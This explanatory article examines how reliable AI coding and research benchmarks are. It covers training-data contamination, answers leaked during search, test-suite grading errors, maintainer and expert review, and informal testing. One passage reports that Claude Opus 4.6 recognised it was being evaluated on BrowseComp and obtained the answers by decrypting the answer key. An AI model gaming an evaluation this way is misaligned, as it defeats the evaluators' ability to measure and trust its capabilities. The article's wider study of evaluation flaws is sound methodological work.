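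A later parallel test, using CharXiv Reasoning, gave a different result. The benchmark asks questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs in its training data. Staff rewrote 100 items to change the correct answer, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Memorized answers can't have helped much, although a model that had learned a chart's contents could have used that knowledge on both versions.

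### The evidence on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, because a solver with only the task description would have to guess what the hidden tests required.

OpenAI then looked for the same problem in three models, one of its own (GPT-5.2-Chat) and one each from Google (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5). GPT-5 questioned them about every task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. It had the task description, the official fix and the tests. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the details itself. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

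All three models reproduced an official fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task description and produced the right class and method, along with the condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, including the file it was in and the exact comment above it. Gemini reproduced the newline fix. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they saw in training, because training had given them details that the description leaves out.

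OpenAI published examples but no count, so outsiders can't tell how many tasks were affected by strong recall. The questioner also had the answers and 15 turns to draw them out of the model. This helps the procedure find exposure, but a model working normally on a bug gets no such prompting. When OpenAI ran its checks on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

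### From exposure to inflation

Recall proves that a model has seen a task, but a task it has seen is not necessarily one it would otherwise have failed. Suppose a model has seen a share $e$ of the tasks. Let $p_1$ be its success rate on those tasks, and $p_0$ the rate it would have had on them without the exposure. If exposure helps only on the tasks seen, then

$$\text{inflation} = e\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

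Recall tests help to estimate $e$, though they probably give too low a figure, and they don't measure $p_0$. A strong model would very likely fix the newline bug anyway, because the bug report suggests the fix. For that task, $p_1 - p_0$ is close to zero even if the model can recite the answer perfectly. The 31 almost impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark, are much better evidence of memory's effect because their $p_0$ should be close to zero. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, memory added about six points to its score, as much as the top score rose in the months before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. The true figure could be lower, since the model may have guessed some of the required details, or higher, since memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

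Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorization had inflated its models' SWE-bench scores. A Claude model compared each patch with the official fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions would have worked, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then rescored its models without the tasks on which any model's patch looked memorized. At a strict setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13 points before any tasks were removed.

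So memorization probably doesn't explain most of that lead. But the method detects memorization only when it leaves a visible trace in the patch, so a model that remembers the idea of a fix and writes it differently would go undetected. As Anthropic added suspicious tasks back, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed level while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks.

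Contamination is hard to define for questions about facts. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Claude Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of its questions correctly with no tools and no written-out reasoning beforehand, but some of the replies were long and worked through the possibilities using general knowledge. Anthropic therefore counted only short replies, and took the resulting 15.1% as a better upper limit on memorization. The model's full score, with tools, was 86.9%.

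*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools when it had four attempts at each. The paper stresses that this needn't be contamination, because a model with broad knowledge of the world can answer questions it has never seen. But such knowledge still inflates a score meant to measure searching. In one experiment, the researchers let models search a document collection after removing everything that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 then scored 8.0%, far worse than without search. The researchers conclude that models often use a search to confirm a guess, and do badly when nothing confirms it.

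### Reworded questions

The formula above assumes that exposure helps only on the tasks a model has seen. Spiesberger and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contains reworded versions of a test. They call a training example a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its pretraining data for the examples closest in meaning to each test question, then had a language model decide which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems from the website Codeforces.

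The researchers measured the effect using MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems written as stories. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained fresh copies on the same set with 500 examples replaced by reworded versions of half the MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated copies scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on that half. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which they had not seen in any form.

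This is a problem for parallel tests like GSM1k. In another experiment, training on half of MuSR raised scores on both halves by about 20 points. Scores would not have dropped on a newly written set of MuSR-style questions, and an evaluator could have wrongly concluded that the model was uncontaminated.

The estimate of 10 to 11 points for a realistic amount of contamination depends on generous assumptions. The researchers took the duplicate rate, 4 per question in every 10,000 training examples, from MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that versions of them are common. They found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. At the MBPP rate, one training example in twenty came from a single benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score on the unseen half fell from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training.

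It is also unclear how shallow the learning was. Olmo 3 did no better on a related benchmark of detective stories, but its score there was close to chance before the training. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the model's score on HumanEval, a different set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than overfitting. The study shows that training on reworded questions can raise a score by about ten points, but it does not show how much this has raised the scores of the leading models, whose training data is secret.

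### Answers found during the test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web while answering medical exam questions. They distinguished between finding a benchmark's web page, finding a page that contains the question or its source, and finding a page that contains the question with its answer. They detected the first from web addresses, the second from overlapping text, and the third with an LLM judge. On one benchmark, the judge found 83% of the leaks that people found and raised no false alarms.

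On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent that the paper studied most closely found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. It got about 98% of those questions right, compared with 84% of those for which it found only the benchmark's web page. If the leaked answers caused that whole difference, they added about 3 points to the agent's overall score. The paper's largest estimate, 4 points, comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but the agent found an explicit answer to only three of those, enough to add 2 points at most. The rest may be due to chance or to a difference in difficulty between the groups of questions. Commercial agents also find leaked answers. Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam set.

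The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was taking the BrowseComp test and obtained the answers. Anthropic improved its checks and found 11 unintended solutions it had missed in a version of the test where several agents work together. It then blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got 8 right, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The inflation was tiny, but evaluators can no longer assume that an answer key is safe just because it is hard to access.

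### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions secret keeps exact copies out of training data and answers off the web, but it also makes the questions harder to check. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, with engineers reading the descriptions, tests and official fixes, and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Outsiders can't do that with a private set, so they have to trust whoever owns it. This is most awkward when the owner also develops the model being tested. Anthropic cites gains on its internal benchmarks as evidence that memorization doesn't explain Mythos Preview's results, and nobody else can examine those benchmarks. It seems better for an independent body to hold the questions and let a few outside reviewers audit them. Even then, as NLP News points out, testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the questions.

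Some public tests regularly replace their questions. ArXivMath, for example, takes new problems each month from recent mathematics papers. Even monthly replacement may not be fast enough. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training data for these models may overlap with the June 2026 problems on which Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1. That set also has only 49 problems, so a score of 91% has a standard error of about 4 points.

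*LiveBrowseComp* goes further, with questions that require facts from the 90 days before its makers wrote them, excluding major news. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. People needed about the same effort on both tests, so harder questions are probably not the main reason for the drop. But some of the drop must come from the loss of ordinary background knowledge, which is useful in real searches. The test will also become less reliable as new models train on text from those 90 days.

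Each refresh of a benchmark's questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. If a model scores 70% on the January questions and its successor scores 75% on the June ones, the June questions may just have been easier. Running the old model on the new questions solves this, but only while the old model is available. Anthropic, for example, had to replace Gemini 3 Pro as the grader in one of its tests because that model is no longer available. A benchmark that changes every few months is therefore more useful to a buyer choosing between current models than to someone forecasting progress.

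Restricting internet access can make a test less realistic. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions, lets the model open only links that have already come up in its search, and has another model check every transcript for leaked answers. It counts confirmed cases as wrong. This keeps most of the web available, but the blocklist can only cover known leaks. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments, which are safer. A fixed collection of documents, like the one in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, also gives every model the same material. However, an agent searching a tidy collection doesn't have to cope with broken pages or out-of-date sources, so its score is weaker evidence about research on the open web.

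### Fresh tasks of one's own

A developer who tries a model on a new bug in her company's private code avoids most of these problems. Nobody has published the fix, so the model can't have memorized it and can't find it online. This is one of the clearest advantages of hands-on testing over public benchmarks.

The advantage is smaller for tasks that people make up on the spot. Someone quickly testing a model's programming will probably ask for something short and familiar, and the MBPP results suggest that the training data already contains many versions of it. That doesn't matter if the tester needs a model for routine jobs of this kind, but success on them doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar ones.

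Popular test prompts become contaminated in the same way as benchmarks. For example, many models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Once people had posted the question with the right answer and explanations of the mistake, a correct reply was no longer good evidence that a model could count letters in other words. Unpublished prompts can also reach a developer, since Anthropic trains on conversations from users who have agreed to this. Testers can keep their prompts private and opt out of such training, or change the details each time, for instance by asking about a long and obscure word.

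## Automatic grading compared with expert review

A task that no model has seen still needs a grader, and every grader makes mistakes. It can accept an unsatisfactory attempt (a *false pass*) or reject a satisfactory one (a *false fail*). Software tests make both errors, and so do the experts whose judgment evaluators use to check the tests.

### How grading errors affect a score

Let $\theta$ be the share of a model's attempts that are truly satisfactory. If the grader accepts a share $a$ of the good attempts and a share $b$ of the bad ones, the reported score is

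$$s = \theta a + (1-\theta)\,b$$

Suppose 70% of a model's attempts are good, and an automatic grader accepts 90% of the good attempts and 20% of the bad ones. The score is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$, only one point below the true rate. Out of 100 attempts, the grader misjudges 13, rejecting seven good ones and accepting six bad ones. These errors nearly cancel in the score, but they still matter to someone who wants to use a particular answer, because about 9% of the attempts that passed are bad and about 23% of those that failed are good.

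In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether the items that models recommended were in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these errors partly cancelled out, they moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

How well the errors cancel depends on the model. With the grader from the example, a model whose true rate is 95% scores 86.5%, and one whose true rate is 20% scores 34%. The gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of $a - b$, here 0.7, so a ten-point lead looks like seven. The models stay in the right order if $a$ and $b$ are the same for both, but these rates may differ between models. For example, a model with a true rate of 65% scores 72.5% if its bad work is plausible enough that the grader accepts 40% of it. That puts it ahead of a model with a true rate of 70%, which scores 69% with the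 original values of $a$ and $b$.

An evaluator who knows $a$ and $b$ can work backwards to the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges. To estimate $a$ and $b$, someone has to regrade a sample more carefully, and a small sample can make the correction useless. The recommendation study had only three examples of films outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for films were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer put one experimental condition 11.3 points above another. Correcting each condition separately cut the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so it was no longer clear which condition was better.

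### Good work that tests reject

The programmers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for every other fix that would work.

The tests for one task, `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, can reject a correct solution because of a function's name. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of how software is organised. The issue asks for the diagrams to use type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The official fix does part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions the name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore gets an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

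OpenAI now calls these *overly strict tests*, because they enforce details of the official fix that a good solution doesn't need. *Underspecified prompts* leave out a requirement that the tests check and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. In a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the original pull request fixed three faults in one function, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested behaviour, so incomplete fixes pass. The last category, *misleading prompts*, points the model towards the wrong behaviour.

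OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks the tests were too strict, in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

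The 59.4% refers to the 138 audited tasks, so the audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Tests that reject good solutions make tasks look hard, so a sample of tasks that models fail will contain more of these tests than the benchmark as a whole. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about OpenAI's sample in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. The other 362 tasks probably have few tests that reject every good solution, since o3 solved those tasks reliably. They may well have tests that are too lenient, which the audit wasn't designed to find.

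Brand and Denain had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 to be invalid. That is 35% of the tasks they examined, well below OpenAI's 59.4%, although Brand and Denain's tasks were if anything harder. Part of the difference may come from the number of reviewers, because six people have more chances to notice a flaw than one or two. Reviewers also disagree about how much a competent programmer should infer from a vague issue.

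OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automatic filter, which checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

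The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Missing tests may be harder to notice because they don't cause failures. The engineers never saw the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any problems the filter missed.

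OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't remove the broken tasks and rescore the models. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

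Models can pass many of the tasks that reviewers flagged as broken. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate has reached 80.3%, but it couldn't exceed 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Models may have memorised some of the fixes, and low-coverage tests make a broken task easier to pass. But some of the flagged tasks are probably fairer than the reviewers thought, because a strong model can infer their requirements from the surrounding code.

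### Bad work that tests accept

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for incorrect patches that the benchmark's tests had accepted. It applied stricter tests to 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard. GPT-5 wrote the new tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for code that was near the official fix but that the old tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them.

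One task concerns how Django passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text, because the other program accepts only text. The original tests use only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail for a user whose settings gave the password as a number.

The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, almost 20%. The leading agent dropped from first place to fifth, as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Tests can be just as lenient on a benchmark that is much harder for models. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

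But GPT-5 was shown the official fix when it wrote these tests, so some of them may have the same fault as the `get_annotation` test. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the official fix. They corrected these tests before reporting their main result. With those 53 tasks left out, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%. Two of the researchers also classed 47 of 100 rejected patches as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. No outside reviewer confirmed these judgments, and some are open to dispute. For example, the issue about Django's password, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numbers, so the new test may catch a real bug or may add a requirement nobody stated.

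The PatchDiff study, by Wang, Pradel and Liu, shows how often such cases remain unclear. It covered 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, as Wu and colleagues report. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and running all of them showed that 68 patches were wrong. Newly generated tests then found 260 patches that behaved differently from the official fix on some input. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. The share of incorrect patches in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

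Adding tests that a patch must also pass can only shrink the set of accepted patches, so it lowers $b$ but can also lower $a$. In Yu and colleagues' study, the stricter tests took 16.6 points off the best agent's score as false passes. If that agent had also written correct patches for all 82 tasks that OpenAI considers flawed, and the tests had rejected every one of them, correcting for these false fails would add 16.4 points back. This is an extreme case, since the agent surely got some of those tasks wrong. Still, its true rate could be almost anywhere between 62% and 79%, depending on which auditors are right and how well it did on the flawed tasks.

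### Maintainers as graders

METR asked maintainers whether they would merge the patches, which avoided the problem of writing better tests. For its March 2026 study, it recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

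The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a human or a model had written it. METR spread patches for the same issue over separate rounds, and found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits, and a maintainer might remember a human patch merged years before.

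Some of the conditions favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which projects normally expect contributors to write. On the other hand, the maintainers had none of the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch. METR told them only that the patches had passed a set of tests.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had previously accepted them all. Many of the rejections must have been over small things, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Standards may also have changed since the projects merged the patches. An expert's rejection is therefore weaker evidence of bad work than it seems.

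To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This is the correction formula from above with $a = 0.68$ and $b = 0$. After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the models' attempts, while the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

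The standard error of 2.7 leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the 68% has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the maintainers' real acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 points at 81%.

Setting $b$ to zero also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should have rejected. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 of 30 merged fixes meant to speed up software brought no significant gain or made it slower. If METR's maintainers accepted 10% of the patches that passed the tests but shouldn't have been merged, the adjusted gap would be about 28 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to find reasonable assumptions that would eliminate it.

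The gap also varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is impossible to tell whether their larger gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual maintainer's.

### Why maintainers said no

The mix of reasons for rejection (poor code quality, damage to other code or a bug left unfixed) changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches left the bug unfixed. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became patches whose only problem was code quality, but maintainers didn't accept many more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on it than Anthropic's models. In test scores alone, most of these changes would look like the same kind of progress.

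METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, here the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, but METR considers it well established that the tests give much longer horizons.

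It is much less clear whether maintainers also saw slower progress. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

METR concludes that someone who reads a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without further guidance. It also says the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers down in an earlier study. METR does not claim that the models are unable to write patches that maintainers would accept. Better prompts might fix many of the style problems, and the models had no chance to respond to a review. The study used one scaffold, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet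 4.5, so the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

### Why METR found so few false fails

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a patch they considered good. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks it audited were flawed.

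The two percentages measure different things, however. OpenAI asked whether tasks that a strong model kept failing were fair. METR asked whether 31 patches, drawn from a pilot and a later check, were good. An unfair test produces a false fail only when the model's work is otherwise good.

A rough calculation shows that both results can be true. A model that passes 58% of SWE-bench Verified, about the average in METR's study, fails 210 tasks. If these include all 82 tasks that OpenAI considers flawed, flawed tasks make up 39% of its failures. If one in three of its patches for those tasks is good, false fails are 13% of its failures. METR found one case in 27, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 19%, including 13%.

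METR's assumption also becomes less reliable as models improve. A model that passes 80% of the benchmark fails only 100 tasks, and most of those could be flawed. A failed test is good evidence of bad work by a weak model, but when one of the strongest models fails, the test may be more likely to be at fault than the model's work.

### How far experts agree

METR's 68% comes from comparing maintainers' judgments with earlier decisions by the same projects. Another way to measure how noisy expert judgment is is to have two experts judge the same work. How often they agree is a poor measure by itself, because they will sometimes agree by chance. If two maintainers each accepted 68% of patches at random, they would both accept 46% and both reject 10%, so they would agree 56% of the time.

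*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two maintainers agreed on 80% of patches, kappa would be $(0.80 - 0.56)/(1 - 0.56)$, or about 0.55.

Kappa can mislead too. The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of its 47 human patches, all of which the projects had originally accepted. Accepting 68% at random would match the original decisions just as often, so kappa is zero whether or not the maintainers were guessing. To measure how well they can tell good patches from bad, METR would have needed to include human patches that the projects had rejected. The study can't provide a kappa between maintainers either, because the two from scikit-learn divided the patches between them.

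Le and colleagues, whose results Wu and colleagues summarise, asked 35 professional developers to assess 189 automatically generated patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%), far more than the 6% or so expected if they had tossed coins, but they split on more than a third. People seem to agree more when they only have to say what code contains, rather than whether it is right. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), two researchers labelled what kind of check, if any, each of 384 pieces of test code contained, and reached a kappa of 0.77.

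### Expert comparisons in other professions

Most professional work has no equivalent of a test suite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of such work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. Each task is a request, usually with files attached, for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

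For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with one by a human professional. They saw the request, the files and the two unlabeled products, then decided which product was better or called a tie. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each result, for a total of nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model in 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

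The blinding was only partial, as in METR's study. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert with a view about AI could often have guessed which work came from a model and let that view affect their judgement.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave each judgment a score $H$ of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts on the same product is

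$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a tie and a clear preference count as half agreement. On average, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure. The researchers also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

The automatic grader's raw agreement rate is five points below the experts', but it achieves only about three quarters of their agreement beyond chance. Leaving ties aside, two graders who picked a winner at random would agree about half the time, so the experts' 70.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.42 and the automatic grader's 65.7% to roughly 0.31. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, explaining that the usual versions are less suited to ordered scores. Weighted versions exist for such scores, and reporting one would have made the comparison clearer.

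For both kinds of grader, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, and lower for the models a buyer would consider. The averages therefore overstate how reliable the graders are on those models. The automatic grader did worse on the output of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

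Using several model judges may not solve this. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) graded GDPval tasks with three smaller models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and any two of them gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. The figure for the experts uses a different measure, so the two aren't directly comparable. Judges can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer or better-formatted documents.

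Averaging nine expert judgments per task smooths out one person's bad day or unusual taste, and a model's overall rate can be fairly precise even though single verdicts are unreliable. But if most experts are swayed by attractive slides, asking more of them won't help either. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, so the ranking depends partly on how much weight experts give to each.

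A loss in GDPval doesn't always mean that the work was bad. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed a sample of GPT-5's losses to other experts, these experts preferred the model's version in about 23% of the ratings. They rated roughly 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Most often, they rated the work as acceptable but weaker than the human version. A company that only needs usable work could therefore count about 70% of these losses as successes.

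Experts can also write down their standards in advance, so they don't have to review every new model. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, open-source maintainers helped write the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the remaining criteria add up to a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, so this kind of grading leaves far more room for improvement than SWE-bench Verified does. The score is also repeatable, whereas a maintainer's verdict can vary from day to day. But the maintainers have to anticipate what could be wrong with a patch, while a reviewer who reads the finished code can object to problems that nobody thought to list.

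## What hands-on testing catches

People who try a model on their own work can also catch problems that nobody listed in advance, even a habit that has no name yet. This is the best argument for hands-on testing, but the method is hard to study because every tester does something different and few write down what they did.

### How people try out models

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on sites such as X and Reddit. About 82% said they had tested models informally with their own prompts or tasks. Of those who answered a question about benchmarks, 86% had at some point found that a model felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested.

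The second figure is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it looks, because a respondent could answer yes after being surprised by just one model in years of daily use. The researchers also asked people to rate how closely their impressions matched published results on a scale from 1 to 7, and half chose 5 or 6. Almost all the respondents were technical, and people who volunteer for a study of informal testing probably do more of it than most people.

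About three quarters of the testers surveyed try tasks from their own work, and two thirds compare answers from different models. About 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model copes, and 39% repeat a prompt to see whether the answer changes. Only 10% have a consistent set of test prompts, while half improvise. Nearly all judge correctness, but many also care about clarity (59%) and how well the answer fits their way of working (41%). They most often thought benchmarks failed to measure this fit, followed by style and the handling of vague requests.

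Itzhak and colleagues then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models to find passages in which someone tried a model on a particular task and gave a subjective verdict, and checked the results by hand. One reviewer wanted an explanation in terms of cooking for a non-technical audience, and cared whether it felt familiar and accessible. The researchers chose the sources for variety, so the collection illustrates what testers do but not how common each habit is.

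Testers differed in both what they asked and how they judged the answers, so two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

### Changing the request and the standard

To measure how much this matters, the researchers automated hands-on testing. Their method starts with a short description of a user, such as a statistics student who knows little Python and needs clear, well-explained code. A language model turns the description into a profile that covers how this user would phrase a request and assigns weights from 1 to 5 to qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work.

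In the second step, a model rewrites benchmark tasks to match the profile. One task from MBPP+, an extended version of the MBPP Python exercises, is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the rewritten versions, the beginner asks for simple code to paste into a notebook, an explanation before each block and a few small experiments to try, while the advanced developer asks for the finished code and a very brief note on the idea and its efficiency. As a control, the researchers also reworded each task without adding anything about the user.

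Two models then answer every version, and the benchmark's tests check their code. If only one answer passes, it wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, and their verdicts, weighted according to the profile, determine the winner. The judges see each pair in both orders because order can influence their choice.

The most striking results came from comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won on 100 MBPP+ tasks.

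| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original prompts, the judges compared the same answers for all four users, so the gap between 3% and 91% comes entirely from the standard they applied. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's. A beginner who didn't ask for an explanation got one only from GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-5.1 could explain when asked. Adding one to three words, such as "simple", raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner only to 16%, so most of the change depended on the fuller request.

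Correctness explained little of the difference between the two models. When the researchers counted every task that both models solved as a tie, more than nine in ten comparisons on the original prompts were ties. A pass/fail score would hardly have distinguished them on these exercises.

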